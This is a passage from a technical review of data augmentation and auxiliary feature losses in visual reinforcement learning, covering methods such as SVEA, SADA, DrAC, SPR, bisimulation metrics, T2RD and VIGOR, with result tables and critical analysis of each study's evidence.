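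Hansen and colleagues measured how much augmentation changes a critic's output by taking DrQ agents already trained with small shifts and comparing their Q-values for the same images before and after augmentation. Random convolution, overlay and random geometric distortion changed the values considerably, and even the small shifts used in training changed them slightly. The measurement shows how far off a critic is when it first receives strongly augmented images, but gives little evidence of how quickly training would close the gap.

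SVEA computes Q-targets from clean images to avoid faulty targets, and includes clean copies of the current image in the critic's loss to avoid over-regularisation. It trains the actor on clean images only, with a stop-gradient that prevents the actor's loss from changing the shared encoder.

### What SVEA's tests found

Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ under six augmentations on five control tasks, and SVEA needed less experience to learn in 27 of the 30 comparisons. DrQ improved when it averaged over more views, but it needed about six times as much computing time to match SVEA. In tests with random convolution, the clean target and the mixing of clean and altered images each contributed to SVEA's result, which suggests that both problems were real.

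They also trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a mark, follow a moving mark and push a cube to a mark. The test scenes varied the camera pose, colours, lighting and background. The table gives success rates with a convolutional encoder, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Reach: training | Reach: test | Moving mark: training | Moving mark: test | Push: training | Push: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
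| DrQ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

On the push task, random convolution largely prevented DrQ from learning. With the same augmentation, SVEA did almost as well as plain DrQ in the training scene and succeeded nearly twice as often as plain DrQ in the test trials, though it still failed in about half of them.

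Poor performance in training does not always mean poor generalisation. On the two easier tasks, DrQ with random convolution did worse than plain DrQ in the training scene but better in the test scenes. It even did better in the test scenes than in the training scene. Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because it learned only from altered images.

Stable training does not guarantee generalisation either. When SVEA used a vision transformer encoder, which divides images into patches and learns how they relate, it succeeded in 82% of push trials in the training scene but only 17% in the test scenes.

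### Is the problem variance or bias?

Hansen and colleagues attribute both problems to high variance in the Q-targets. They measured higher variance in DrQ than in SVEA when both used random convolution. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites high variance in Q-value estimates as one way strong augmentation disrupts training.

Hu and colleagues dispute this explanation. They trained one agent that used random convolution when calculating the Q-target and one that didn't, and recorded the targets during training.

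| Quantity | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean target, with convolution | 64.05 | 112.44 | 140.78 | 166.42 | 185.92 |
| Mean target, without | 84.96 | 148.46 | 197.10 | 221.67 | 239.35 |
| Variance, with convolution | 1.228 | 1.109 | 1.148 | 1.323 | 1.306 |
| Variance, without | 0.882 | 0.812 | 0.885 | 0.757 | 0.795 |
| "Bias", with convolution | 52.88 | 67.44 | 54.20 | 63.89 | 55.36 |
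| "Bias", without | 77.40 | 60.48 | 50.40 | 43.22 | 28.75 |

The reported "bias" is the mean squared difference between the training targets and the discounted rewards that followed in sampled episodes. A mean squared error normally also includes variance, but here the variance is too small to matter much.

At 500,000 steps, convolution had raised the variance by 64%. The standard deviation rose from about 0.9 to 1.1 in Q-value units, with a mean target of around 200. The typical error, the square root of the "bias", was about 7.4 with convolution and 5.4 without, which is too large for noise of about one point to account for directly.

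The table does not rule out variance as a cause, because noise early in training could lead to lasting errors, as in the example with the maximum. The two agents also learned different policies, so their true values differed. The lower mean target with convolution could reflect underestimated values, a worse policy or both.

At 100,000 steps, the error was smaller with convolution than without it. After that, it stayed roughly the same with convolution but fell by more than half without it. Convolution seems to have kept the critic from improving, rather than making it worse from the start.

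Hu and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible alterations. A shift of up to 4 pixels has 81 versions, whereas random convolution has infinitely many, so the critic needs more updates to learn that they all show the same state, and its targets are wrong until it does. When they used random convolution or rotation in the targets on a walking task, performance improved with four updates per training step instead of one. This fits their explanation, but extra updates also average over more random draws, so the improvement could come from less bias, less variance or both.

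They also propose an early test of whether an augmentation is safe to use in the targets. After 100,000 steps, they alter the same image in two random ways and compute the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows this similarity for the critic's features on the walking task. Each column shows a SVEA agent trained with a different augmentation, and small shifts are the baseline.

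| Alteration of the image | Blur | Overlay | Random convolution | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own strong augmentation | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.883 | 0.660 |
| Small random shifts | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.962 |

Blur and overlay were about as easy to ignore as small shifts, or easier, and using them in the targets did not hurt performance. Convolution and rotation scored below the baseline, and using them in the targets slowed learning. Since overlay counts as a strong augmentation, how much an augmentation changes the picture is a poor guide to whether it will damage the targets.

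The test covers only one task, and the overlay and convolution scores differ by only 0.056. Because it compares only copies of the same image, an encoder that gave every state nearly the same features would also score close to 1. The test should therefore also check that different states remain distinguishable.

The dispute over whether augmented targets suffer mainly from noise or bias matters little to most users, because computing targets from unaugmented next images avoids both the noise from augmentation and the critic's errors on augmented images. It matters more to someone who wants to use augmented targets. Averaging each target over several augmented views should be enough if the main problem is noise, but if it is bias, the critic needs more training before its values on augmented images can serve as targets.

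### Should the actor see augmented images?

SVEA's actor never trains on strongly altered images, so it can become robust to them only through the encoder it shares with the critic. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) identifies two ways this can fail.

The critic's head, rather than the encoder, may learn to ignore the background, as in the earlier brightness example. The critic's loss is then low, but the actor still responds to the background.

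The other failure concerns geometric augmentations, such as rotations and large shifts, which move the contents of the image. Photometric augmentations, such as random convolution and overlay, change only colour and light. Almuzairee and colleagues argue that a convolutional encoder can learn to ignore photometric changes but that its output always changes when the image rotates or shifts. This matches what they observed in their own encoders, though a network that averaged its features over all positions would largely ignore shifts. When the output does change with rotation, an actor trained only on upright images receives features from a rotated image that it was never trained on.

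Their method, SADA, trains the actor on both views. Without SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the actor's loss is

L_actor = −½ [Q(s, π(s)) + Q(s, π(t(s)))]

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses. The actor receives the clean image in the first term and the augmented one in the second, but the critic rates both actions using the clean image, where its estimates are more accurate. Both terms are lowest when the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest on the clean image, so the loss also pushes the policy towards invariance. The critic trains as in SVEA, on both views with targets computed from clean images.

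Almuzairee and colleagues tested variants of this recipe on six control tasks, with five runs each. Every variant except plain DrQ trained with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 180 degrees, random convolution, overlay and combinations of these. The scores are average episode rewards in unseen scenes, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | Geometric changes | Photometric changes |
|---|---|---|
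| SADA | 690 | 658 |
| SADA, all images altered in the actor's update | 410 | 581 |
| SADA, all images altered in the critic's update | 358 | 312 |
| SADA, only clean images in the critic's update | 655 | 432 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| DrQ, all images altered | 217 | 246 |
| DrQ, no strong augmentation | 184 | 322 |

Augmenting every image in the critic's update halved SADA's average score, which supports computing targets from clean images. But this variant also removed the clean current images from the critic's loss, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from augmenting the targets.

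Training the actor on altered images accounts for most of the geometric robustness. When only the actor was trained on them, the geometric score was 655, close to the full method's 690 and far above SVEA's 232. The photometric score fell to 432, below SVEA's 527, so training the critic, and through it the encoder, on altered images also helps with changes in colour and background.

SADA's lead over SVEA on photometric changes is consistent with the idea that the critic's head was handling some of the visual variation that the encoder should handle, but failed training runs may explain part of the gap. On a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, SVEA scored 821 ± 322 under mild colour changes, while SADA scored 969 ± 5. SVEA's wide interval suggests that some of its runs never learned the task.

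### Why PPO needs different treatment

SADA's recipe does not carry over directly to PPO, which compares a new policy with an old one. PPO first collects episodes with the current policy, π_old. For each action taken, it estimates the advantage Â, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It then updates the policy using the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

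and maximises the smaller of ρÂ and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)Â, where clip limits ρ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The limits can vary, but 0.2 on either side of 1 is common. Once the policy has moved far enough from the old one on a given action, clipping removes the incentive to move it further.

Before the first update, the two policies are identical and ρ is exactly 1. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that feeding augmented images to the new policy breaks this property. The ratio becomes

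ρ = π_new(a | t(s)) / π_old(a | s)

If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.4 on the clean image and 0.1 on the augmented one, the probability ratio ρ starts at 0.25. If the action was worse than expected, clipping removes its gradient, so the actor learns nothing from it. If the action was better than expected, the gradient remains but has only a quarter of its proper weight. The ratio also stops measuring how far the policy has moved on clean images, so clipping no longer keeps the policy stable on the images it uses to collect data.

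DrAC computes PPO's probability ratio from clean images and uses augmented ones only in its two consistency terms. Raileanu and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. On three of the games, PPO did worse when trained directly on greyscale or randomly convolved images than when trained without augmentation. With the same augmentations, DrAC did at least as well as PPO without augmentation.

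The mismatch does not always ruin training. When each game used the augmentation that suited it best, direct augmentation averaged 131% of plain PPO's score on new levels, compared with 138% for DrAC. DrAC's policy term alone reached 127%, and its value term alone reached 115%. So under PPO, too, training the actor for invariance can help if the ratio is computed without the augmented images.

### Vision-language-action models

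Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, studied where to apply augmentation in two much larger robot policies, pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.5. In each, a pretrained vision-language backbone processes the camera images and the instruction, and an "action expert" turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The backbone's weights were frozen, and PPO trained only the action expert and a new value head, which served as the critic.

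Both models learned from demonstrations and then trained on ten table-top tasks for up to 300 rounds of PPO. The robot always acted on clean images, and only the updates used augmented ones. When only the critic received augmented images, its loss weighted clean and augmented views equally, as in SVEA. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the unseen-scene figure is an average over five kinds of visual change in LIBERO-Plus.

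| Training | pi-0.5: training tasks | pi-0.5: unseen scenes | GR00T N1.5: training tasks | GR00T N1.5: unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 78.8 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 27.0 |
| PPO without augmentation | 93.2 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 66.0 |
| Overlay, actor and critic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Overlay, actor only | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlay, critic only | 98.0 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 66.0 |
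| Shift, critic only | 95.8 | 78.9 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| Overlay and shift, critic only | 93.6 | 75.9 | 95.4 | 69.0 |

Augmenting the actor's images destroyed skills that the models already had. Grooten and Vanschoren stopped three of the four failing runs after 100 rounds.

Augmenting only the critic's images helped both models, but with different augmentations. For pi-0.5, overlay raised success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8% and under camera changes from 45.7% to 55.1%. For GR00T N1.5, overlay raised success under sensor noise but lowered it under camera changes, and the average stayed the same. Shift raised GR00T's success under camera changes from 39.4% to 58.8%. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the augmentation that resembles the changes a model handles worst.

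They suggest that the collapse occurs because the augmented actor produces too many bad actions, which leads PPO to clip too many updates. In the failing pi-0.5 runs, the share of clipped updates did rise, as did the distance between the old and new policies. But the robot never acted on an augmented image, so bad actions on those images could do damage only through the update. The mismatched ratio that Raileanu and colleagues described explains the collapse more directly, and it also explains the extra clipping.

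The mismatch may also be much larger here than in a video game with 15 possible actions, because these models output five movements at a time. If each movement is seven numbers, the ratio depends on 35 numbers. Suppose overlay shifts the centre of the policy's distribution by half a standard deviation in each of them. For a typical stored action, the ratio would start at about exp(−35 × 0.5² / 2), or 0.013, instead of 1.

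Grooten and Vanschoren present their result as the opposite of SADA's, but the two studies differ in more than model size. SADA's actor loss contains no ratio to an old policy, so this problem cannot arise there. SADA also trains its encoder from scratch, whereas the backbone here is pretrained and frozen. The experiment shows that augmented images should not enter PPO's ratio in these models. The actor might still benefit from them in another way, since none of the placements included a separate consistency term like DrAC's.

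The benefit of augmenting only the critic also needs a different explanation from SVEA's, because the critic's loss cannot improve a frozen backbone. Grooten and Vanschoren argue that the critic instead helps through the advantage estimate. PPO computes it from the differences

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

by adding up the current and later values of δ, with less weight on later ones. A critic that has trained on varied images, they argue, gives more robust advantages, and so a better signal to the actor.

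This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the critic computes these advantages on clean images, so its invariance to overlay does not affect them directly. To help the actor, augmentation would have to make the critic's values on clean images more accurate, for instance by preventing overfitting. The actor would then learn better actions on clean images, but nothing in its loss would teach it to act the same way on altered ones. A generally better policy might also perform better in unfamiliar scenes, but that would not easily explain why, for GR00T, shift added 10 points in unseen scenes and only 1 on the training tasks.

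In GR00T, the critic's training on augmented images may affect the actor more directly. In the listed settings, GR00T's value head takes features from the action expert, whereas pi-0.5's takes them from the backbone. Unless a stop-gradient separates the value head from the action expert, the critic's loss on augmented images would also train part of GR00T's actor. Grooten and Vanschoren plan to repeat the experiments with a trainable backbone, which would let the critic's loss shape the features that the actor uses, as in SVEA.

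Each setting had only one training run, which weakens the evidence for the improvements more than the evidence for the collapse. All four runs with an augmented actor ended close to zero or well below their starting point, which is unlikely to be chance. Evaluating the same trained model twice changed the average by 0.06 points for pi-0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but this does not show how much a second training run would differ. All seven pi-0.5 runs that augmented only the critic, including five strengths of overlay, beat the run without augmentation, but all seven comparisons use that one run as the baseline. The main overlay run also took the lead late. After 200 rounds, the baseline was ahead by up to 12 points on camera changes and sensor noise, the two categories that account for most of overlay's final advantage.

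## What do auxiliary losses on features enforce?

The losses in the previous sections act on Q-values or action probabilities, so they shape the encoder only indirectly. An auxiliary loss can act directly on the encoder's features. Training then minimises L_RL + λ · L_aux, where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the auxiliary loss and λ is its weight.

Researchers first added auxiliary losses because reward alone trains an encoder slowly. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) reports scores on a walking task after 500,000 steps. SAC trained on images scored 42 without an auxiliary loss, 847 with one such loss and 902 with another. SAC given the robot's joint positions and speeds directly scored 948.

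Those scores come from the training scene. In a changed scene, performance also depends on which image details the features encode, and most auxiliary losses affect this without using the reward.

### Reconstructing the image

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, added a decoder g, a network that rebuilds the image from the features. If squared error measures the quality of the copy, the loss is

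L_rec = ‖g(f(s)) − s‖² + λ₁ ‖f(s)‖² + λ₂ ‖θ_g‖²

where θ_g stands for the decoder's weights. The last two terms keep the features and weights small. The method, SAC-AE, trains the encoder on this loss and on the critic's loss, but blocks the actor's gradient. An actor update that changed the shared encoder would also change the critic's values, from which the actor learns.

A squared-error reconstruction loss favours features that encode whatever fills most of the image. In an 84 × 84 image, a ball 3 pixels wide and 3 high covers 9 of the 7,056 pixels, or 0.13%. Omitting the ball barely raises the loss, even if the reward depends entirely on where the ball is, while omitting a patterned wall raises it far more. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) argues that features trained by reconstruction cannot discard irrelevant detail, because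 the decoder needs it to reproduce the image.

Storing such detail is not always harmful. Yarats and colleagues replaced the static background with bouncing coloured balls, and SAC-AE still learned its tasks. PlaNet and SLAC, two methods that also learn to predict how the scene will develop, did far worse. SAC-AE's critic could learn to give the balls little weight because they were there throughout training, an opportunity that an agent trained in front of a static wall doesn't have.

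### Telling images apart, or making views agree

CURL replaces reconstruction with a matching problem. For each stack of frames in a mini-batch, it makes two random crops. Given the features u of one crop, the network has to pick out the other crop of the same stack, called the positive, from among crops of other stacks, called negatives. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

L_CURL = −log [ exp(uᵀWv₊) / Σᵢ exp(uᵀWvᵢ) ]

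Here v₊ is the positive's feature vector, the sum covers the positive and all the negatives, and W is a learned matrix. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, written f̄ below, computes the v's under a stop-gradient. This loss does not use the reward, but the critic's loss, which does, also trains the encoder.

SODA, the method that Hansen and Wang introduced alongside their benchmark, uses no negatives. It only asks the features of an augmented view to match those of the clean image:

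L_SODA = ‖norm(p(f(t(s)))) − sg[norm(f̄(s))]‖²

where norm(·) scales a vector to length 1 and p is a small network called a predictor. The formula leaves out some intermediate layers. The critic and actor train on clean images only, so strong augmentation reaches them solely through the encoder.

A toy example shows how differently these two approaches treat the background. Suppose a mini-batch has four images where the robot is on the left or right and the wall is grey or blue. An encoder can represent either property, both or neither, coding each one it represents as −1 or +1. Cropping leaves both properties visible, while recolouring makes the wall grey or blue at random in each view. The agreement loss is the plain squared distance between the two views' features. The table gives the lowest value each loss can reach.

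| Features contain | Contrast, crops | Agreement, crops | Contrast, recolouring | Agreement, recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Robot's side | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wall colour | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |

When the augmentation is cropping, an encoder that represents only which side the robot is on cannot distinguish two images that differ only in wall colour, so the contrastive loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Representing the wall colour as well removes that loss. A contrastive loss therefore preserves background detail if the detail varies between images and survives the augmentation.

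An agreement loss has the opposite effect. If the augmentation recolours the wall, any trace of wall colour in the features raises the loss. The loss therefore removes from the features whatever the augmentation changes, but it neither removes nor preserves other information, such as the robot's position.

In the bottom row, the contrastive loss under recolouring is as low as when the features contain no colour, because W can give the colour a weight of zero. A learned layer between the features and the loss can provide part of the invariance in place of the features, just as a critic's head can.

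### Why the features do not all become the same

As the top row of the table shows, an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image satisfies an agreement loss perfectly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this failure collapse. Hansen and Wang describe SODA's aim as maximising the mutual information between the features of the two views, but this mutual information is zero when the features are constant.

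Negatives prevent collapse by giving constant features a high loss. With 128 candidates, constant features give every candidate the same score, so the InfoNCE loss is log 128, or 4.85. Another option in the survey is to penalise correlations between features and keep their variances close to 1, which rules out constant features because their variance is 0.

Predictors, stop-gradients and slowly updated copies work differently. Constant features still give a loss of zero, but training becomes less likely to reach them. A case with a single feature shows why. Let the encoder multiply a number x by a weight w, and let augmentation add independent noise to give x′. Both x and the noise average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The slow copy's weight is w̄. The loss and its slope are

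E[(w·x′ − w̄·x)²], with slope 2(1.25w − w̄)

If w and w̄ both start at 1, the slope is 0.5, so gradient descent lowers w. The copy, w̄, follows, and both shrink towards zero despite the stop-gradient on w̄·x. A slow copy delays this, because w settles at about 0.8w̄ and then falls only as w̄ falls. If the copy closes 0.5% of the gap at each update, the weights take about 700 updates to halve.

Adding a predictor that multiplies the feature by p changes the slope to 2p(1.25pw − w̄), which is zero at p = 0.8 and w = w̄ = 1. The predictor now applies the shrinkage that the noise causes, so the encoder can keep its scale. This works only if the predictor adapts quickly enough, and large networks have many more ways to collapse than this example does.

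Reinforcement learning also discourages feature collapse, because a critic that receives the same features for every state cannot fit different Q-targets. This effect is weak when rewards are rare or the critic's estimates are noisy. The features can also collapse partially, with many carrying the same information. According to the survey, this affects contrastive methods as well.

### Predicting later features

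*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced SPR, which trains the encoder to support predictions about the future. A dynamics model M starts from the current features and applies the recorded actions one at a time:

ẑ₀ = f(s_t), ẑₖ₊₁ = M(ẑₖ, a_{t+k})

*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the full loss. Without its projection layers, it is

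L_SPR = −Σₖ cos(p(ẑₖ), sg[f̄(s_{t+k})])

where cos is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over K future steps. SPR needs neither negatives nor a decoder. When it also augments the images, the features have to be consistent across views as well as predictable over time.

SPR favours features that can be predicted from the current features and the agent's actions. An unpredictable flickering light adds prediction error, so the encoder can lower SPR's loss by leaving the light out of its features. This loss does not include the reward.

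Yue, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a game's value may depend on a few pixels, such as those showing a treasure, while SPR's loss reflects the whole image. They measured how far the Q-values of SPR's predicted features were from the returns the agent collected, and found that the error grew early in training and stayed high.

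Their method, VCR, compares the Q-values of predicted and real states:

L_VCR = Σₖ (1/|A|) Σₐ (Q(ẑₖ, a) − Q̃ₖ(a))²

A is the set of actions. For the action the agent took, Q̃ₖ(a) is a Q-target built from the rewards recorded over the next few steps. For every other action, it is a target network's value for that action in the real state, with a stop-gradient applied.

VCR uses a Q-consistency loss that compares predicted features with real ones, instead of comparing two views. The predicted and real features may differ in any way that leaves the Q-values unchanged, so on its own the loss lets the encoder discard information that doesn't affect value. A constant output cannot satisfy the loss because rewards vary. VCR also keeps SPR's loss because early Q-values are too inaccurate to train the dynamics model, so the encoder still has to support the prediction of visual detail.

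Yue and colleagues tested variants on 26 Atari games with 100,000 interactions per game. A score of 100 equals human performance, and the table gives the mean of the middle half of all runs.

| Auxiliary loss | Score |
|---|---|
| SPR | 33.7 |
| SPR and reward prediction | 35.4 |
| SPR and value agreement, recorded action only, no reward in the target | 30.9 |
| SPR and value agreement, all actions, no reward in the target | 34.0 |
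| VCR | 39.7 |

Matching the critic's current values barely helped or even did harm, while a target that included the recorded rewards added 6 points. Yue and colleagues suspect that the variants without reward interfere with Q-learning. Predicting the reward separately added less than 2 points, so access to reward does not account for the whole gain. They also found that removing SPR's predictor did not hurt performance, which suggests it is not always needed to prevent collapse. All these scores come from games whose appearance did not change.

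### Comparing how states behave

Bisimulation metrics define in advance how far apart two states should be. States x and y are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states:

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ · W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a)) ]

P(·|x, a) is the distribution of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. d is defined in terms of itself, and applying the definition repeatedly makes it converge. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

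Two states with the same robot pose, one in front of a grey wall and the other in front of a blue one, have a distance of 0 because all their current and future rewards are the same. If two states differ only by 1 point of reward three steps later, their distance is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The distance also limits how much their optimal values can differ: |V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trains the encoder so that distances between features match this metric. For two sampled transitions, the loss is

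L_DBC = (‖f(x) − f(y)‖₁ − |r_x − r_y| − γ · W(P̂_x, P̂_y))²

where P̂_x and P̂_y are the predicted distributions of the next features. The reward therefore enters the feature loss directly. Two visually different states should get the same features if they behave alike, and two similar-looking ones should not if they behave differently.

The loss can compare only states that are in the replay buffer. If every stored image has a grey wall, the loss does not train the encoder to treat a blue wall the same way, even though the metric requires this. Rare rewards are also a problem, because until the agent finds a reward, all states appear to behave alike and the loss pulls their features together. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) addresses such cases, and according to the survey its remedies include limiting the size of the features and adding a task, predicting the agent's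 actions.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, object to comparing rewards at all. They discuss π-bisimulation, a version of the bisimulation metric that compares only the rewards the agent would get by following a policy π. If jumping is best in two states but earns 1 point in one and 5 in the other, this metric separates the states even though the best action is the same. If the optimal policy moves left in one state and right in another, and earns 1 point in each, the metric can give the two states a distance of 0. The original bisimulation metric avoids the second error because it compares rewards action by action.

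Their policy similarity metric compares optimal actions instead:

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(P^π*(·|x), P^π*(·|y))

D measures the difference between the two action distributions, P^π* is the distribution of next states under the optimal policy, and W now uses d* as its ground metric. The second term extends the comparison to future actions. Bisimulation thus corresponds to agreement in values, while the policy similarity metric corresponds to agreement in policy. The reward affects the policy similarity metric only by determining which policy is optimal.

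Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that finds the most similar state in a familiar environment and copies the optimal action there. The agent's total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times d* at the starting state. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 199 and the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when d* is below about 0.5.

The encoder is trained with a contrastive loss that uses the similarity Γ = exp(−d*/β), where d* is the metric and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each state in one environment, the positive is the most similar state in another, and each negative has weight 1 − Γ. A state that calls for the same behaviour therefore hardly counts as a negative, however different it looks, which reduces the pressure to store background detail. The test tasks included a game in which a block has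 to time its jump over an obstacle. The drawback is that computing the metric requires several training environments and a good policy for each.

### T2RD: separating content from style

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) introduces T2RD, a method that combines agreement, reconstruction and prediction. The encoder's output is split into content μ and style ε, with 100 numbers each, and SAC's actor and critic receive only the content. In the three losses below, a prime marks features of a strongly augmented view, and unprimed features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder applied to the clean image.

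Agreement: ‖μ′_t − μ_t‖²

Cross-reconstruction: ‖g(μ′_t, ε_t) − z_t‖²

Cross-dynamic prediction: ‖M(μ′_t, a_t) − μ_{t+1}‖²

The decoder g reconstructs the clean image's features z_t instead of its pixels. It combines the augmented view's content with the clean view's style, so any colours from the augmentation that remain in the content should make the reconstruction less accurate. Wang and colleagues add the third loss because the content may still include irrelevant details, such as the robot's shadow. Reward influences the encoder's training only through SAC.

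These losses do not guarantee the intended split between content and style. The style ε_t comes from the same clean image as z_t, so the decoder could rebuild z_t from style alone if ε were large enough. The content could then be constant, and all three losses would still be zero. The limited size of ε, the predictor, the slow copy and SAC's need for informative content discourage this outcome.

As printed, the algorithm also never trains the final layer that produces style. It takes ε_t from the slow copy, which receives no gradient, and does not use the augmented view's style in any loss. The code that Wang and colleagues ran may differ.

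Their visual evidence leaves the question open. When they showed one robot pose against 80 backgrounds, the content features clustered and the style features scattered, but an untrained style layer would also respond to a new background. Images reconstructed from augmented content and clean style kept the robot's posture, but the content and style came from the same moment, so the style features could have supplied the posture. Combining the content of one pose with the style of another would show which features store the posture.

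The next table averages T2RD's scores over four test scenes in each of two robot tasks.

| Version | Reach | Peg in box |
|---|---|---|
| Full T2RD | 24.1 | 156 |
| Without dynamics prediction | 22.6 | 146 |
| Without agreement | 21.2 | 120 |
| Without cross-reconstruction | 19.8 | 135 |

Each loss seems to help, but the prediction loss, which is supposed to pick out what matters for the task, contributes least. Most of these gaps could be chance because runs varied a lot. For example, the full method scored 129 ± 91 in one peg scene.

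The choice of augmentation made a larger difference. On a task where a finger spins an object with unfamiliar videos playing in the background, T2RD scored 227 when trained with random convolution, 464 with overlay and 833 with a random choice between the two. This fits the toy example, in which enforcing agreement removes only what the augmentation changes.

On the same task, reconstructing pixels instead of features lowered the score to 486. Predicting the augmented next view instead of the clean one lowered it to 609. Replacing the slowly updated copy with an exact copy lowered it to 720, so the slow updates helped, but training did not collapse without them.

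### VIGOR: agreement along a predicted path

SPR and T2RD use their dynamics models only to train the encoder. Other agents also plan with such a model, called a world model, by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead. An unfamiliar background distorts the features the model starts from, and the error carries over into every later prediction. If the model enlarges errors by 30% per step, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.22 after three steps and 1.4 after ten.

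VIGOR, which Park and colleagues presented in October 2026, trains a world model to resist this. Half the images in each mini-batch get a small random shift, and the other half get a shift followed by an overlay. The dynamics model starts from this mixture of features and predicts H steps ahead. At every step, VIGOR compares the prediction with the features of the real, merely shifted image:

L_DC = Σₕ ‖ẑ_{t+h} − sg[f(w(s_{t+h}))]‖²

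where w is the small shift. The full loss gives later steps less weight. As in SVEA, strongly altered images enter the prediction but not its target.

A second loss, adapted from SODA, aligns the features of the shifted and overlaid versions of each frame. It uses a stop-gradient but no predictor or slow copy of the encoder. The world model's reward and Q-value prediction losses train the same encoder, which discourages feature collapse.

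Park and colleagues tested each part on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two from Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives average returns in unseen scenes, along with each return as a percentage of full VIGOR's score.

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Overlay on every image, no shift | 399.4 (48%) | 148.6 (62%) |
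| Shift and overlay on every image | 516.0 (62%) | 188.6 (79%) |
| Shift only | 690.2 (83%) | 113.4 (47%) |
| Without agreement along predictions | 734.3 (89%) | 111.1 (46%) |
| Without encoder agreement | 770.2 (93%) | 211.0 (88%) |
| Without either loss | 626.5 (76%) | 79.2 (33%) |

Park and colleagues take the 48% figure as confirmation that uniform strong augmentation causes compounding errors in a world model. But that version also lacks the small shift that full VIGOR applies to every image. With the shift restored, the figure is 62%, which is the fairer measure of how much overlaying every image hurts performance. The scores in the 48% case also had a standard deviation of 412, slightly more than their mean, as would happen if about half of them were near zero. This suggests that training failed on some runs or on one of the tasks. SVEA's tests showed that strong augmentation can cause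 such failures without a world model.

The stronger evidence for compounding errors comes from Robosuite, where removing the loss that enforces agreement along the predictions lowered the score by more than half. Aligning the encoder's output alone did not make up for this. On the Control Suite, the two losses mattered about equally.

The effect of the ratio of shifted to overlaid images also depended on the benchmark. Using four shifted images for every overlaid one kept 96% of the score on the Control Suite but only 75% on Robosuite, while using two overlaid images for every shifted one kept 88% and 87% respectively. An even split scored highest on both.

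In further tests on three Control Suite tasks, a contrastive version of the encoder loss did worse than plain agreement, as did a version that kept the same augmentation settings throughout each predicted sequence. Random convolution also did worse than overlay, but it still generalised well, as did a third augmentation that masks some of the image's spatial frequencies. Park and colleagues therefore call VIGOR's robustness "augmentation-agnostic". This is too broad, since all three augmentations change appearance but not geometry, and VIGOR still struggles when the camera rotates.

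They also plotted predicted features in two dimensions for a walking task with changed background colours. VIGOR's predictions from clean and altered images overlapped closely, while those of TD-MPC2, the world-model agent it builds on, did not. Such plots can distort distances. Collapsed features would also overlap, but collapse is an unlikely explanation because VIGOR's returns stayed high in the same scenes.

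### Does predicting dynamics pick out what matters for reward?

Predictable parts of an image can be irrelevant to the task. The shadow that Wang and colleagues want to remove, for example, moves with the robot, so its next position follows from the robot's pose, the action and the light. A prediction loss therefore does not penalise features that encode it. The same holds for a cloud that drifts behind the robot at a constant speed.

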